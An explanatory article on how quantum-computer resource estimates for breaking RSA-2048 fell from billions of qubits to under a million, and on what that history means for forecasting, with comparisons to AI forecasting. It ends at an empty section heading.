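# Forecasting quantum computers that can break encryption, compared with forecasting AI

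## What it takes to break RSA with a quantum computer

RSA is an encryption method that helps secure much of the internet, including website certificates and digital signatures. Its security relies on the difficulty ordinary computers have in finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a procedure for finding those primes quickly with a quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. Nobody is publicly known to have built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run Shor's procedure on numbers as large as those RSA uses in practice. Physicists, cryptographers and governments have tried since 1994 to estimate when somebody will, using methods similar to those for forecasting when AI will match human abilities.

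### RSA and the factoring problem

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman designed RSA in 1977. The owner of a key picks two secret primes and publishes their product, N, together with a second number that anyone can use to scramble a message. Suppose the primes are 3 and 7, so that N = 21, and the second public number is 5. To send the message "2", the sender raises 2 to the fifth power and keeps the remainder after division by 21. Since 2^5 = 32, the scrambled message is 11. The owner unscrambles it with a private number, 17, by raising 11 to the 17th power and keeping the remainder after division by 21, which is 2. The owner used the primes to calculate (3 − 1)(7 − 1) = 12, then chose 17 because 5 × 17 = 85 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. Anyone who can factor 21 can find 17 the same way and read every message sent to that key.

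The common version, RSA-2048, has an N of 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. There is no known practical way to factor a properly generated number of that size on a conventional computer, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

### From factoring to finding a period

Shor's algorithm turns the problem of factoring a number N into the problem of finding the period of a sequence. The sequence consists of the remainders of g, g^2, g^3 and so on after division by N, where g is a number that shares no factor with N. Each remainder is written g^e mod N, where e is the exponent. With N = 21 and g = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six values repeat, so the period is 6.

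The attacker can compute the factors from the period. Since 2^6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, 2^6 − 1 is a multiple of 21, and it splits into (2^3 − 1)(2^3 + 1) = 7 × 9. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3. The method fails if the period is odd or if g raised to half the period is one less than a multiple of N. The attacker then picks another g and starts again.

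An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, because for RSA-2048 the number of steps before the sequence repeats can be hundreds of digits long. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the quantum part finds it. The machine first holds a superposition (a quantum combination) of a great many exponents and computes g^e mod N for all of them together. Reading out a remainder at this point would not reveal the period, so the machine uses interference between exponents that share the same remainder, which are those that differ by a multiple of the period. This makes the final measurement likely to return a number from which an ordinary computer can reconstruct the period. The ordinary computer then checks the candidate and computes the common divisors. If it finds no factor, the whole run starts over.

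Zhang and colleagues used AI agents to write a machine-checked proof of this chain of steps. The proof shows that three attempts on an RSA-2048 key return a factor with probability at least two thirds, using 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates. Those figures leave out hardware noise, which is responsible for most of the resources a real machine would need.

### Physical qubits, logical qubits and the threshold

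A physical qubit is one hardware unit of quantum information, such as a single atom or a small superconducting circuit. Physical qubits fail often. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) noted that the best large devices had only recently achieved error rates of one in a thousand for two-qubit operations, whereas many applications need rates below one in ten billion. Error correction is the proposed way to reach such rates. It spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, and repeated measurements on some of them show where errors have occurred without revealing, and so destroying, the information itself.

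Adding qubits also adds places for errors to happen, so a larger code helps only if the physical error rate is below a critical value, called the threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that encoding is self-defeating above the threshold. As *Quantum algorithms* (2023) defines it, the threshold depends on the particular combination of code, noise model and decoder. The decoder is the conventional software that infers from the measurements what went wrong.

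Most estimates of the resources needed to break RSA assume the surface code, which lays the qubits out on a flat grid and links each one only to its neighbours. Chips can be built that way, and the code tolerates unusually high error rates. *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) put its error threshold at about 1% per operation, compared with about 0.002% for two other codes on the same kind of grid. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8% in more recent simulations.

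The size of a surface code patch is its code distance, d, which is the number of data qubits along one side. A larger distance lets the code withstand more errors at once. Below the threshold, the logical error rate follows an approximate rule:

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, and (d+1)/2 is the smallest number of physical errors that can together cause a decoding error. Raising d by two multiplies the logical error rate by p / p_threshold, which cuts it tenfold if p is a tenth of the threshold but only halves it if p is half the threshold. The number of physical qubits grows with the square of d.

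In the attack described by Gidney (2025) in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, one run uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits for about 12 hours, and the machine checks for errors every microsecond. That makes about 7 × 10^13 occasions on which a logical qubit could fail. For a 93% chance of no failures, the failure rate per occasion has to be about 10^−15. The rule above gives only a proportion, so Gidney takes the distance from fitted projections, which reach 10^−15 at distance 25 when one in a thousand physical operations fails. A logical qubit in active use then occupies 2(25+1)^2 = 1,352 physical qubits, of which 1,249 form the code and the rest leave space between patches.

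The result is very sensitive to the physical error rate. If each step in distance cut errors by a factor of only 2.14, as Google measured on its Willow chip, the same rule would require a distance of about 81 and more than 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit to reach the same target.

### Toffoli gates and magic states

Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is computing g^e mod N, and this work is usually counted in Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Any arithmetic can be built from Toffoli gates and simpler operations. Adding two 33-bit numbers takes 32 Toffoli gates in Gidney's design, and factoring an RSA-2048 number takes about 6.5 billion.

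Toffoli gates take a lot of qubits and time because the surface code does not provide them directly. It offers a limited set of operations on logical qubits that need fairly few resources. For any other operation, the machine has to prepare a special quantum state, called a magic state, in a separate area and use it up in performing the gate. New magic states contain too many errors, so the machine combines several of them into one with a lower error rate. Gidney's factories (the patches of the grid set aside for this) combine eight states, each with an error rate p of 10^−7, into one state with an error rate of 28p², or about 3 × 10^−13, which is used to perform a Toffoli gate. That rate is low enough to run 6.5 billion gates with little risk of an error.

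These factories use qubits that store none of the calculation's data. In the 2012 design by Fowler and colleagues, the factories and their supporting machinery made up more than 94% of the computer. In Gidney's design, six factories take up about a tenth of the computer. Adding more factories allows more Toffoli gates per second but makes the machine larger.

Longer RSA keys would delay an attacker without stopping one. In Gidney's estimates, going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits roughly doubles the logical qubits needed and multiplies the Toffoli gates by about six. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the US National Security Agency answered no to the question of whether larger RSA keys would address the threat, although guidance it issued in December 2026 suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to something better.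 The lasting replacement is post-quantum cryptography, encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum attack.

### What counts as a code-breaking quantum computer

A quantum computer that can break current public-key encryption is usually called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Official definitions are loose. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) defines a CRQC as one "capable of undermining current public-key cryptographic algorithms", without specifying a key size or time limit. A forecast needs a checkable condition, though the looser definition may be enough for policy. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, asked experts about a computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours.

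The 24-hour time limit matters a good deal. A 2019 estimate describes a machine with 20 million qubits that would meet it, finishing in eight hours. Gidney's 2025 design needs under a million qubits but takes about five days per key, so it would not qualify. Yet the smaller machine seems likelier to exist first, and an intelligence agency with a stock of intercepted messages would presumably be willing to wait five days.

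The answer also depends on which cryptosystem the attacker wants to break. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key system, relies on a different mathematical problem that Shor's algorithm also solves, and its keys are much shorter. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a common 256-bit version in minutes. The gap between RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography can be wider on other hardware. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* describes a Caltech design that would use 10,000 atoms and take about three years to break an elliptic-curve key and about a century to break RSA. Whether that machine is "cryptographically relevant" depends on whose key it is used to break and how long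 the information must stay secret.

Babbush and colleagues also distinguish quantum computers by speed. Basic operations are about a hundred to a thousand times slower on neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines than on superconducting, photonic and silicon ones. An attacker trying to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit has about ten minutes on average before the network records it, so only a fast machine is likely to succeed. A slow machine could still attack a dormant account whose public key has been exposed for years.

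None of these definitions requires the machine to be public, but outsiders can score a forecast only against public evidence, and the first machine might exist for some time before the first public demonstration. Babbush and colleagues have already stopped publishing the details of their improved attacks. Secrecy also matters for attacks by ordinary computers. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* a statement by US agencies that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Shortly before, Elon Musk had said that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA-2048, but Business Standard noted that no laboratory has publicly demonstrated this.

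### A falling requirement and a rising supply

Forecasting a CRQC requires comparing, at least implicitly, what the attack needs (how many qubits, of what quality and for how long) with what the best hardware offers. The forecast date is when the hardware is expected to meet that requirement. The gap narrows when somebody builds a better machine, and also when somebody finds a better algorithm or error-correcting code, which lowers the requirement.

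The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA has fallen from billions to about a million, according to Quanta Magazine, while existing machines typically have hundreds. In a hypothetical case where the best machine has 1,000 qubits, the attack needs a million, and the size of the best machine doubles every two years, a machine would be large enough in about 20 years. If the requirement also halved every two years, that would take about ten years. If instead one paper cut the requirement tenfold and it otherwise stayed fixed, the original date would move more than six years earlier without any change in the machines.

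Counting qubits is a simplification, because the qubits must also meet the hardware assumptions behind the estimate. A million qubits with error rates above the error-correction threshold would be useless for breaking RSA. A machine that needs fewer qubits may also be harder to build. Babbush and colleagues judge that half a million qubits with links only between neighbours are probably more feasible than designs with under a hundred thousand qubits that need long-range links. For the same reason, their chart of the falling resource estimates for breaking RSA-2048 leaves out those with more aggressive hardware assumptions.

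Forecasters use three main methods. In a resource estimate, they calculate how many qubits and how much time an attack needs under stated hardware assumptions, but not when such a machine will exist. In expert elicitation, they ask specialists for probabilities or dates and combine the answers, leaving each specialist to compare the requirement with the hardware they expect to be available. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to past measurements, such as the size and error rates of successive machines, and extend it until it reaches the requirement. AI forecasters also use all three methods, usually with computing power in place of qubits, but they have no agreed equivalent of Shor's algorithm from which to calculate how much computing power is enough.

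## Estimates from 1994 to 2019: from billions of qubits to 20 million

In the first years after Shor published his algorithm, physicists disagreed about whether anyone could ever build a machine to run it. By 2009 designers were estimating how large such a machine would have to be, and over the next ten years their estimates fell from more than six billion physical qubits to 20 million.

### The doubts of 1996

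A quantum state decoheres, or loses the properties that a quantum computer relies on, when it interacts with its surroundings. Haroche and Raimond (1996), in *Quantum Computing*, argued that decoherence would keep large calculations "an impossible dream for the foreseeable future". They used a ratio, R = T/t, where T is how long a qubit keeps its state and t is how long one gate takes. Without error correction, one failure can ruin the result, so R must be about the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring even a four-bit number such as 15 would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R would have to be about 400,000. They scaled this up with the cube of the number's length and got 4 × 10^11 for a 400-bit number. If each gate took a tenth of a millisecond, as in an ion trap that physicists in Boulder, Colorado, had recently demonstrated, every qubit would have to keep its state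 for about a year.

Faster gates would not have been enough. A stronger laser shortens the gate in an ion trap, but it also makes the ion more likely to emit a stray photon, which destroys the state. Haroche and Raimond estimated that this limits R to about three million for gates of this type, enough for a four-bit number but not much more. They knew theorists had proposed error correction, but they expected the correcting operations to add errors of their own and thought the method would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates.

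Monroe and Wineland, two of the Boulder physicists, thought this pessimism premature. In *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable* (1996), they conceded that R in their own experiment was only about 10, but said Shor had told them that error correction might stabilise a computation of any length once R passed a fixed threshold, somewhere between 10^4 and 10^8. Haroche and Raimond answered that error correction would put a "tremendous overload" on experiments that were already very hard, and that the dispute would be resolved in time, perhaps in a decade.

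In the late 1990s, several groups proved the threshold theorem. It states that if the error rate is below a threshold and errors in different places are not too strongly related, encoding can in principle make a computation of any length reliable, with an overhead that grows only slowly as the computation gets longer. R is roughly one divided by the error rate per gate, so Shor's range corresponds to error rates between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. The surface code later raised the tolerable error rate to about one in a hundred, or an R of about 100.

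Haroche and Raimond's worry about the overload held up better. In the 2012 design by Fowler and colleagues, one logical qubit uses about 14,500 physical qubits. The experiments also took much longer than a decade. Google's researchers reported a surface code operating below the threshold only in 2024, and some sceptics still doubt that the method will work at the scale needed to break RSA.

### Six estimates and their hardware

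Van Meter, Ladd and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Quantum Computation Architecture Using Semiconductor Nanophotonics*, designed a machine of 65,536 linked chips. Its qubits were electrons held in tiny semiconductor structures called quantum dots, and the design allowed for 60% of the dots being defective. Jones, Van Meter and colleagues (2010), in *Layered architecture for quantum computing*, proposed a flat array of much faster quantum dots controlled by lasers. O'Gorman and Campbell (2016), in *Quantum computation with realistic magic state factories*, allowed links between distant qubits, which suit trapped ions better than chips. Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019), in *Benchmarking the quantum cryptanalysis of symmetric, public-key and hash-based cryptographic schemes*, estimated the resources needed to attack many cryptosystems, including RSA.

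A few months later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) described a design that needs far fewer qubits and compared it with all of these. The table below follows that comparison, with one correction. Cycle time is the time the machine takes for one round of error checks.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Error rate | Cycle time | Links | Million qubit-days at a 1 µs cycle |
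|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meter and colleagues, 2009 | 6.5 billion | 410 days | 0.2% | 49 µs | neighbours | 54,000 |
| Jones and colleagues, 2010 | 620 million | 10 days | 0.1% | 0.25 µs | neighbours | 25,000 |
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 0.1% | 0.2 µs | neighbours | 5,500 |
| O'Gorman and Campbell, 2016 | 230 million | 3.7 days | 0.1% | 10 µs | any distance | 85 |
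| Gheorghiu and Mosca, 2019 | 170 million | 1 day | 0.1% | 0.2 µs | neighbours | 850 |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 7.4 hours | 0.1% | 1 µs | neighbours | 6 |

The last column multiplies qubits by running time, because a designer can often reduce one by increasing the other. It also rescales every design to a cycle of one microsecond, since a machine that runs its checks five times as fast finishes in about a fifth of the time. Without that adjustment, some of the apparent progress would only reflect different assumptions about hardware speed.

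The correction is to the cycle time in the 2012 row, which Gidney and Ekerå list as one microsecond. Fowler and colleagues assumed 200 nanoseconds, so at one microsecond their design would need five times the resources. They also overlooked one of the registers (groups of logical qubits that hold a number), but this matters little because the data took up only about 6% of their machine.

Several other rows need qualifying. The 6.5 billion in the first row counts only the qubits in the error-correcting grid, and Van Meter and colleagues put the full total at several times that. Jones and colleagues mainly considered a 1,024-bit number, which they estimated would take 454 million qubits and 1.8 days. Gidney and Ekerå derived the 2,048-bit figures from other data in the same paper. O'Gorman and Campbell counted 218 million qubits for the magic-state factories alone, and Gidney and Ekerå added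 13 million for data. The factory count leaves out the qubits that check for errors, and including them would double it on many kinds of hardware. The 2012 and 2016 estimates are for 2,000-bit numbers, and a 2,048-bit number would need about 7% more gates.

Gidney and Ekerå consider the 2010, 2012 and early 2019 estimates reasonably comparable with their own, since all four assume the surface code, a flat grid of qubits and an error rate of 0.1% per operation. The 2009 estimate assumes twice that error rate. By their rule of thumb, halving the rate to 0.1% would cut that estimate to about a third, or about 18,000 million qubit-days, close to the 2010 figure. So the tenfold drop in qubits between 2009 and 2010 seems to come almost entirely from assuming better hardware.

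O'Gorman and Campbell's estimate is hard to place in the series. Even with the factories doubled, it comes to about 170 million qubit-days, a fifth of what Gheorghiu and Mosca calculated three years later. But O'Gorman and Campbell's machine needs links between distant qubits, which chip builders may find harder to provide than extra qubits. When O'Gorman and Campbell assumed an error rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the factories shrank from 218 million qubits to 7 million, a larger reduction than any between successive rows of the table.

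### How the 2019 design works

A quantum computer can compute g^e mod N by going through the exponent e one bit at a time and multiplying a running product by a number known in advance if the bit is 1. Gidney and Ekerå start from a simple version of this procedure and improve it in stages. If N is n bits long, the exponent in the simple version has 2n bits, and the multiplication for each bit takes 2n additions modulo N (additions that keep only the remainder after division by N). Each modular addition takes five ordinary additions, and each ordinary addition takes 2n Toffoli gates. The total is 2n × 2n × 5 × 2n = 40n³ Toffoli gates, or about 340 billion for RSA-2048.

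In 2017, Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad found that an attacker can look for the sum of the two primes, which is a shorter exponent than the period of g. An ordinary computer first calculates y = g^(N+1) mod N. The quantum computer then finds the exponent d for which g^d gives the same remainder y. For a large RSA number, d is almost certainly p + q, because g^((p−1)(q−1)) leaves a remainder of 1 and (p − 1)(q − 1) equals N + 1 − (p + q). The attacker already knows the product N, so can find the primes by solving x² − dx + N = 0. For N = 21, the sum is 10, and the solutions of x² − 10x + 21 = 0 are 3 and 7.

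The sum of the primes has only about half as many bits as N, so the quantum computer can use shorter exponents. It needs two, totaling 1.5n bits instead of 2n, which cuts the count to 30n³ Toffoli gates. A single correct run also yields the factors with at least 99% probability.

**Simpler addition modulo N.** To add modulo N, the machine normally has to compare each sum with N and subtract N if the sum is too large. Christof Zalka's method instead stores a number k as a superposition of k, k + N, k + 2N and so on. Ordinary addition then has almost the same effect as addition modulo N, and a few extra qubits can make the error as small as needed. This lowers the count to 12n³.

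The largest reduction in gates comes from windowed arithmetic, which handles several bits at once. Gidney and Ekerå take five bits of the exponent together with five bits of the number they are multiplying. These ten bits have 1,024 possible values, and an ordinary computer calculates beforehand what to add for each. The quantum computer looks up the right entry, in superposition, and adds it once. For RSA-2048, the lookup takes about 1,024 Toffoli gates and the addition about 4,096. They replace 25 separate additions of about 8,192 gates each, a fortyfold reduction. The total falls to about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, or 2.7 billion for RSA-2048 once smaller terms are included.

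The calculation needs about 3n logical qubits, or roughly 6,200, in three registers of n qubits each for the running product, a workspace and the entry from the table. The exponent needs very few qubits because the machine processes only a few of its bits at a time and reuses the qubits that held them.

To save time, the design splits each long addition into two halves that run in parallel. Normally the upper half would have to wait for the carry from the lower half, so Gidney and Ekerå add a short stretch of extra qubits, called a runway, to hold that carry until later. For RSA-2048, one runway in the middle nearly halves the time per addition and adds only a couple of per cent to the qubits and gates.

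Each round of lookup and addition takes about 37 milliseconds: 14 for the lookup, 22 for the addition and one for tidying up. The addition can't go faster because each step waits ten microseconds for the conventional control computer to interpret one measurement and choose the next. The attack takes somewhat over 600,000 rounds, or about seven hours. With more careful settings, Gidney and Ekerå reduce a run to 5.1 hours. They accept a 31% chance that the run fails and has to restart, so the expected time is 7.4 hours, which they round up to eight in the title.

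The qubit count comes from the layout, which in the simplified version is a grid of 226 by 63 patches, each the size of one logical qubit. At code distance 27, a patch takes 1,568 physical qubits, for a total of about 23 million. More careful settings reduce this to 20 million. About a quarter of the grid holds 28 magic-state factories, and the rest stores the data or provides room to move and combine it. Gidney and Ekerå describe the results as ballpark figures with large systematic uncertainties.

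### Better algorithms and better error correction

The algorithm hardly changed across the earlier estimates, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of saving. Van Meter and colleagues, Fowler and colleagues, and O'Gorman and Campbell all assumed 40n³ Toffoli gates, and Jones and colleagues used the 2009 version of the algorithm. Fowler and colleagues used seven magic states of a simpler kind for each Toffoli gate, or 280n³ in total. For 2,048 bits that comes to 2.4 trillion, the same number Gidney and Ekerå report for Gheorghiu and Mosca.

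The 2012 and early 2019 designs therefore do the same amount of work in about the same time, with the same error rate and cycle time, but the first needs a billion qubits and the second 170 million. That sixfold reduction must come from error correction, including more efficient factories.

Both kinds of saving contributed to the drop from Fowler and colleagues' estimate to Gidney and Ekerå's. The better algorithm cut the number of Toffoli gates about 125-fold. Factories also improved, so each gate needed about one-fiftieth as many factory qubit-cycles (qubits multiplied by cycles). In 2012 a factory took up 800,000 physical qubits and produced two magic states every 500 cycles, and each Toffoli gate used seven states. The 2019 factory took up about 190,000 qubits and produced a state roughly every 140 cycles, and each Toffoli gate needed only one. The number of physical qubits needed to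 store each logical qubit fell from 14,500 to 1,568.

At equal cycle times, the total resources needed fell only about 900-fold, although multiplying the 125-fold and 50-fold savings gives more than 6,000. Both savings apply mainly to the factories, which made up nearly all of the 2012 machine. Once the factories were small, storing and moving the data took the most resources. Gidney and Ekerå also estimated that a version with one factory instead of 28 would still need 16 million qubits and would take six days.

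The split between the two kinds of saving is also somewhat arbitrary. A computation with fewer gates can tolerate a higher error rate per gate, so it can use a smaller code. Fowler and colleagues chose their largest code distance, 34, so that two trillion magic states would contain almost no errors. The better algorithm therefore indirectly caused some of the reduction to distance 27.

### What a forecaster could have inferred

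A forecaster in 2012 had good reason to treat a billion qubits as an upper limit, because any design that needed fewer qubits on the same hardware would lower the estimate. In the 2012 paper's design, factories took up nearly all of the machine, so much better factories could have brought the total down towards the 58 million qubits that held the data. Fowler and colleagues also calculated that an error rate ten times lower would reduce the machine to 130 million qubits.

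Arithmetic that needed fewer gates was also available. In 1998 Zalka published a version of the algorithm with 12n³ Toffoli gates, less than a third of the number that the machine designers were still using more than a decade later. Zalka's way of storing numbers modulo N dates from 2006, and early forms of windowed arithmetic date from 2005 and 2006. A forecaster who read only the papers on complete machines would have missed much of this. The shorter exponent and the 2019 factories, however, did not yet exist.

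In 2015, Michele Mosca, who later co-authored the early 2019 estimate, gave a range of tens of millions to a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design needs 20 million, at the low end of that range, even though they made more cautious assumptions about hardware speed than the source of the billion-qubit figure. They thought the low end should now fall as well, but declined to predict how far because that depends on future advances in codes, circuits and hardware.

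Fitting a trend to the series would have produced a poor forecast. The adjusted measure for comparable designs halved about every 1.7 years between October 2010 and February 2019. At that pace, the next 140-fold reduction would have taken about twelve years, but Gidney and Ekerå published it three months later.

The effect on a forecast of qubit numbers is just as large. A line from the 2012 estimate of a billion qubits through the February 2019 estimate of 170 million reaches about 31 million by May 2025. If the line instead goes through the May 2019 estimate of 20 million, it reaches about 600,000, close to Gidney's 2025 estimate of under a million. The second forecast would have looked impressive, but it depended on a single paper that changed the result fiftyfold and that no one could have predicted from the earlier estimates.

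The steps are irregular partly because few people publish complete estimates, while the ideas behind them accumulate elsewhere. Gidney and Ekerå combined techniques that had appeared between 1994 and 2019, including several that Gidney had published in the preceding months. Progress on the parts was therefore more gradual than the changes in the headline estimates. The size of a step also depends on which part of the machine is largest at the time. Better factories saved hundreds of millions of qubits when factories took up most of the machine, but by mid-2019 they could save only a few million.

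A forecaster in 2019 could have used this to guess where the next large reduction would come from. The week before Gidney and Ekerå released their paper, Daniel Litinski had published rough calculations suggesting that factories could need up to ten times fewer resources. Factories took up only a quarter of the grid, so that would not have changed the total much. Shrinking storage could have reduced it more, because most of the logical qubits sit idle most of the time while the machine processes others. Gidney and Ekerå suggested storing each idle logical qubit in about 1.5d² physical qubits instead of 2(d + 1)², or protecting groups of them with a second code on top of the surface code. They had not simulated either idea, so they left both out of their estimate.

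## The 2025 estimate: under one million qubits with the same hardware assumptions

In May 2025 Gidney estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in less than a week, down from 20 million qubits in the 2019 estimate. Both estimates assumed the same hardware: a flat grid of qubits with links only between neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a microsecond for each round of error checks, and ten microseconds for the control computer to react to a measurement. The reduction therefore came entirely from better methods and a longer running time.

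The 2025 design needs about 900,000 qubits for a five-day attack. Running longer would have done little by itself to reduce the number of qubits, since even the six-day version of the 2019 design needed 16 million. The 2025 design combines a new way of doing the arithmetic with denser storage for idle logical qubits and much smaller factories.

### Arithmetic with fewer qubits than the number has bits

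The 2019 design has three registers of about 2,048 logical qubits each. The earlier designs that used the fewest qubits needed about 1.5 logical qubits per bit of N, and according to Gidney, people widely assumed that one per bit was the minimum. A remainder after division by N is about as long as N, so storing it seemed to require at least one qubit per bit.

In 2019 May and Schlieper showed that Shor's algorithm still works if the machine outputs only one bit of each remainder, although about half the runs then give no useful result. But every known way to compute that bit produced the whole remainder first, and they left open whether this could be avoided. In 2024 *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Factoring*, by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, described a way to compute the bit without first producing the whole remainder.

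The method represents a large number by its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, with N = 21, g = 2 and the exponent 5 (101 in binary), the machine has to multiply 2^1 = 2 by 2^4 = 16, which gives 32. Dividing 32 by 11 leaves 10 and dividing it by 13 leaves 6, and no other number below 11 × 13 = 143 leaves the same pair. The machine can find both remainders without computing 32. Since 16 leaves 5 and 3 when divided by the same primes, it only has to work out 2 × 5 = 10 and 2 × 3 = 6.

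For RSA-2048, the product in Gidney's version can be more than 400,000 bits long, and representing it takes about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each. For each prime in turn, the machine computes the product's remainder, uses it to add a precalculated amount to a running total, and erases the remainder so that the same few qubits can be reused for the next prime. After the last prime, the total gives g^e mod N.

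The full total would still be 2,048 bits long, but Gidney's design keeps only the leading 33 bits. In the older procedure, each multiplication works on the result of the one before, so a rounding error near the start would grow until it ruined the answer. The new procedure rounds only in the final additions, where errors only add up. To stop the remaining error from spoiling the interference, the machine starts the total in a superposition of many values, which blurs the unreliable low bits.

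Two steps in this argument have been tested but not proven. First, the method needs a set of primes whose product is very close to a multiple of N, and Gidney conjectures that a random search can always find one. For the RSA-2048 challenge number, a 128-core computer found a set of 25,000 primes in ten seconds. Second, Gidney assumes that the blurring makes runs fail only about as often as a simplified random model predicts, and simulations on small numbers support this.

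The new method needs many more qubits for the exponent because it reads the exponent again for every prime and so has to store all of it, whereas the 2019 design could reuse the exponent's qubits as it went along. Ekerå and Håstad's shorter exponents make this practical, and an attacker can shorten them further by spreading the work over more runs. For a chosen parameter s, the exponent has about 1,024 + 2,048/s bits and the attacker needs s + 1 good runs. Gidney uses s = 8, which means 1,280 bits and nine good runs.

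It also needed far more gates at first. The preliminary estimate by Chevignard and colleagues was 1,633 logical qubits and 60 runs of about 50 billion Toffoli gates each, or roughly 3 trillion gates in total. Gidney puts their total at 2 trillion, which is still several hundred times the 2019 figure, and calls this trade of more gates for fewer qubits "strikingly inefficient".

Gidney reduced the gate count to 6.5 billion. Handling six bits of the exponent at a time saves many gates, because it requires fewer multiplications and shortens the product, so fewer primes are needed. The algorithm also saves gates by moving directly from one prime to the next, adding the differences between their tables without first undoing the previous prime's work. Keeping 33 bits of the total instead of one also means few runs are wasted. The count is still more than twice the 2.7 billion gates of the 2019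 design.

### Denser storage and smaller factories

Most of the 1,280 exponent qubits are idle at any moment because the machine reads only six at a time. *Yoked surface codes* (Gidney, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the second code that Gidney and Ekerå suggested for such qubits in 2019. This version stores nearly three times as many logical qubits in the same number of physical qubits, using the same grid and links.

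An ordinary surface code patch has to reach an error rate of 10^−15 on its own, which takes 1,352 physical qubits including spacing. In a yoked code, the machine arranges smaller patches in a grid and regularly measures joint parities across the rows and columns. *Trident* (2026) compares these measurements to a checksum, the extra digit that reveals a mistyped account number. A wrong parity shows that some patch has failed, and the decoder can use the measurements inside each patch to work out which one most likely failed. Each patch therefore needs much less error protection of its own. *Trident* gives a code distance of 11 for the two-dimensional version, against 25 for an ordinary patch.

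Gidney allows 430 physical qubits for each logical qubit stored this way. The number comes from fitted curves, because nobody can directly simulate events as rare as one in 10^15. Gidney deliberately made the fit more pessimistic than in the original work on yoked codes. The stored qubits are slower to use, because the machine has to copy a qubit's value into an ordinary patch before computing with it.

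The factories shrank because of magic state cultivation, which Gidney, Shutty and Jones introduced in *Magic state cultivation* (2024). Cultivation improves a single magic state, whereas older factories combine many poor ones into a better one. The machine prepares the state in a small code, checks it repeatedly and keeps it only if every check passes. It then enlarges the code until the state is as well protected as the rest of the data (*The limits of magic-state cultivation*, 2026). Most failures show up while the state still occupies few qubits, so starting again wastes little. Gidney, Shutty and Jones estimated that cultivation takes about a tenth of the qubits and time of earlier methods.

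In the RSA design, cultivation replaces only the first stage of each factory, and the eight-to-one combining step remains. Even so, each factory shrinks from 15 by 8 patches in the 2019 design to 3 by 4, and it produces states at about the same rate. Gidney uses six factories, which together supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, compared with one about every 5 microseconds from the 28 factories in 2019.

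### Counting the qubits and the days

The machine is largest while it is adding to the running total. At that point it contains:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored exponent | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Data in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

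Gidney rounds this up to a million, mainly because copying exponent bits out of storage might interfere with the storage's parity checks. Nobody had simulated the storage under that kind of load.

The table also shows roughly how much each method contributed. If the exponent were stored in ordinary patches, the machine would need about 1.2 million more physical qubits. Six factories of the 2019 size would add another 0.9 million. Without either improvement, the total would be about 3 million. Most of the drop from 20 million therefore comes from the new arithmetic and the slower supply of magic states that goes with it.

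Gidney allows two milliseconds for each addition or table lookup, which gives a running time of 12.07 hours per run. The attacker needs nine good runs, but approximations spoil a few, so the expected number is 9.2, which takes 4.63 days. About 7% of runs will also contain an error that the surface code fails to correct, and dividing by the remaining 93.3% gives 4.96 days. The attacker can't tell which runs have these errors, but if the final calculation on an ordinary computer fails, they can collect a few extra runs and try different combinations of nine. The runs are independent, so someone with several machines could finish sooner.

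Qubits multiplied by running time, the measure used above to compare the older estimates, fell much less than the number of qubits alone. It went from about 6 million qubit-days in 2019 to 4.5 million in 2025. If it had kept falling at its pre-2019 pace, it would have reached about half a million by May 2025.

Part of this difference comes from a design choice. Gidney chose the highlighted settings to minimise the gate count multiplied by the cube of the logical qubit count, and describes the cube as an arbitrary way to favour small machines. Someone who cared more about speed would have published an estimate with more qubits and a shorter runtime. A forecaster who fits a curve to published qubit counts is therefore also extrapolating what designers choose to optimise.

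### Gidney's forecast and later work on the same hardware

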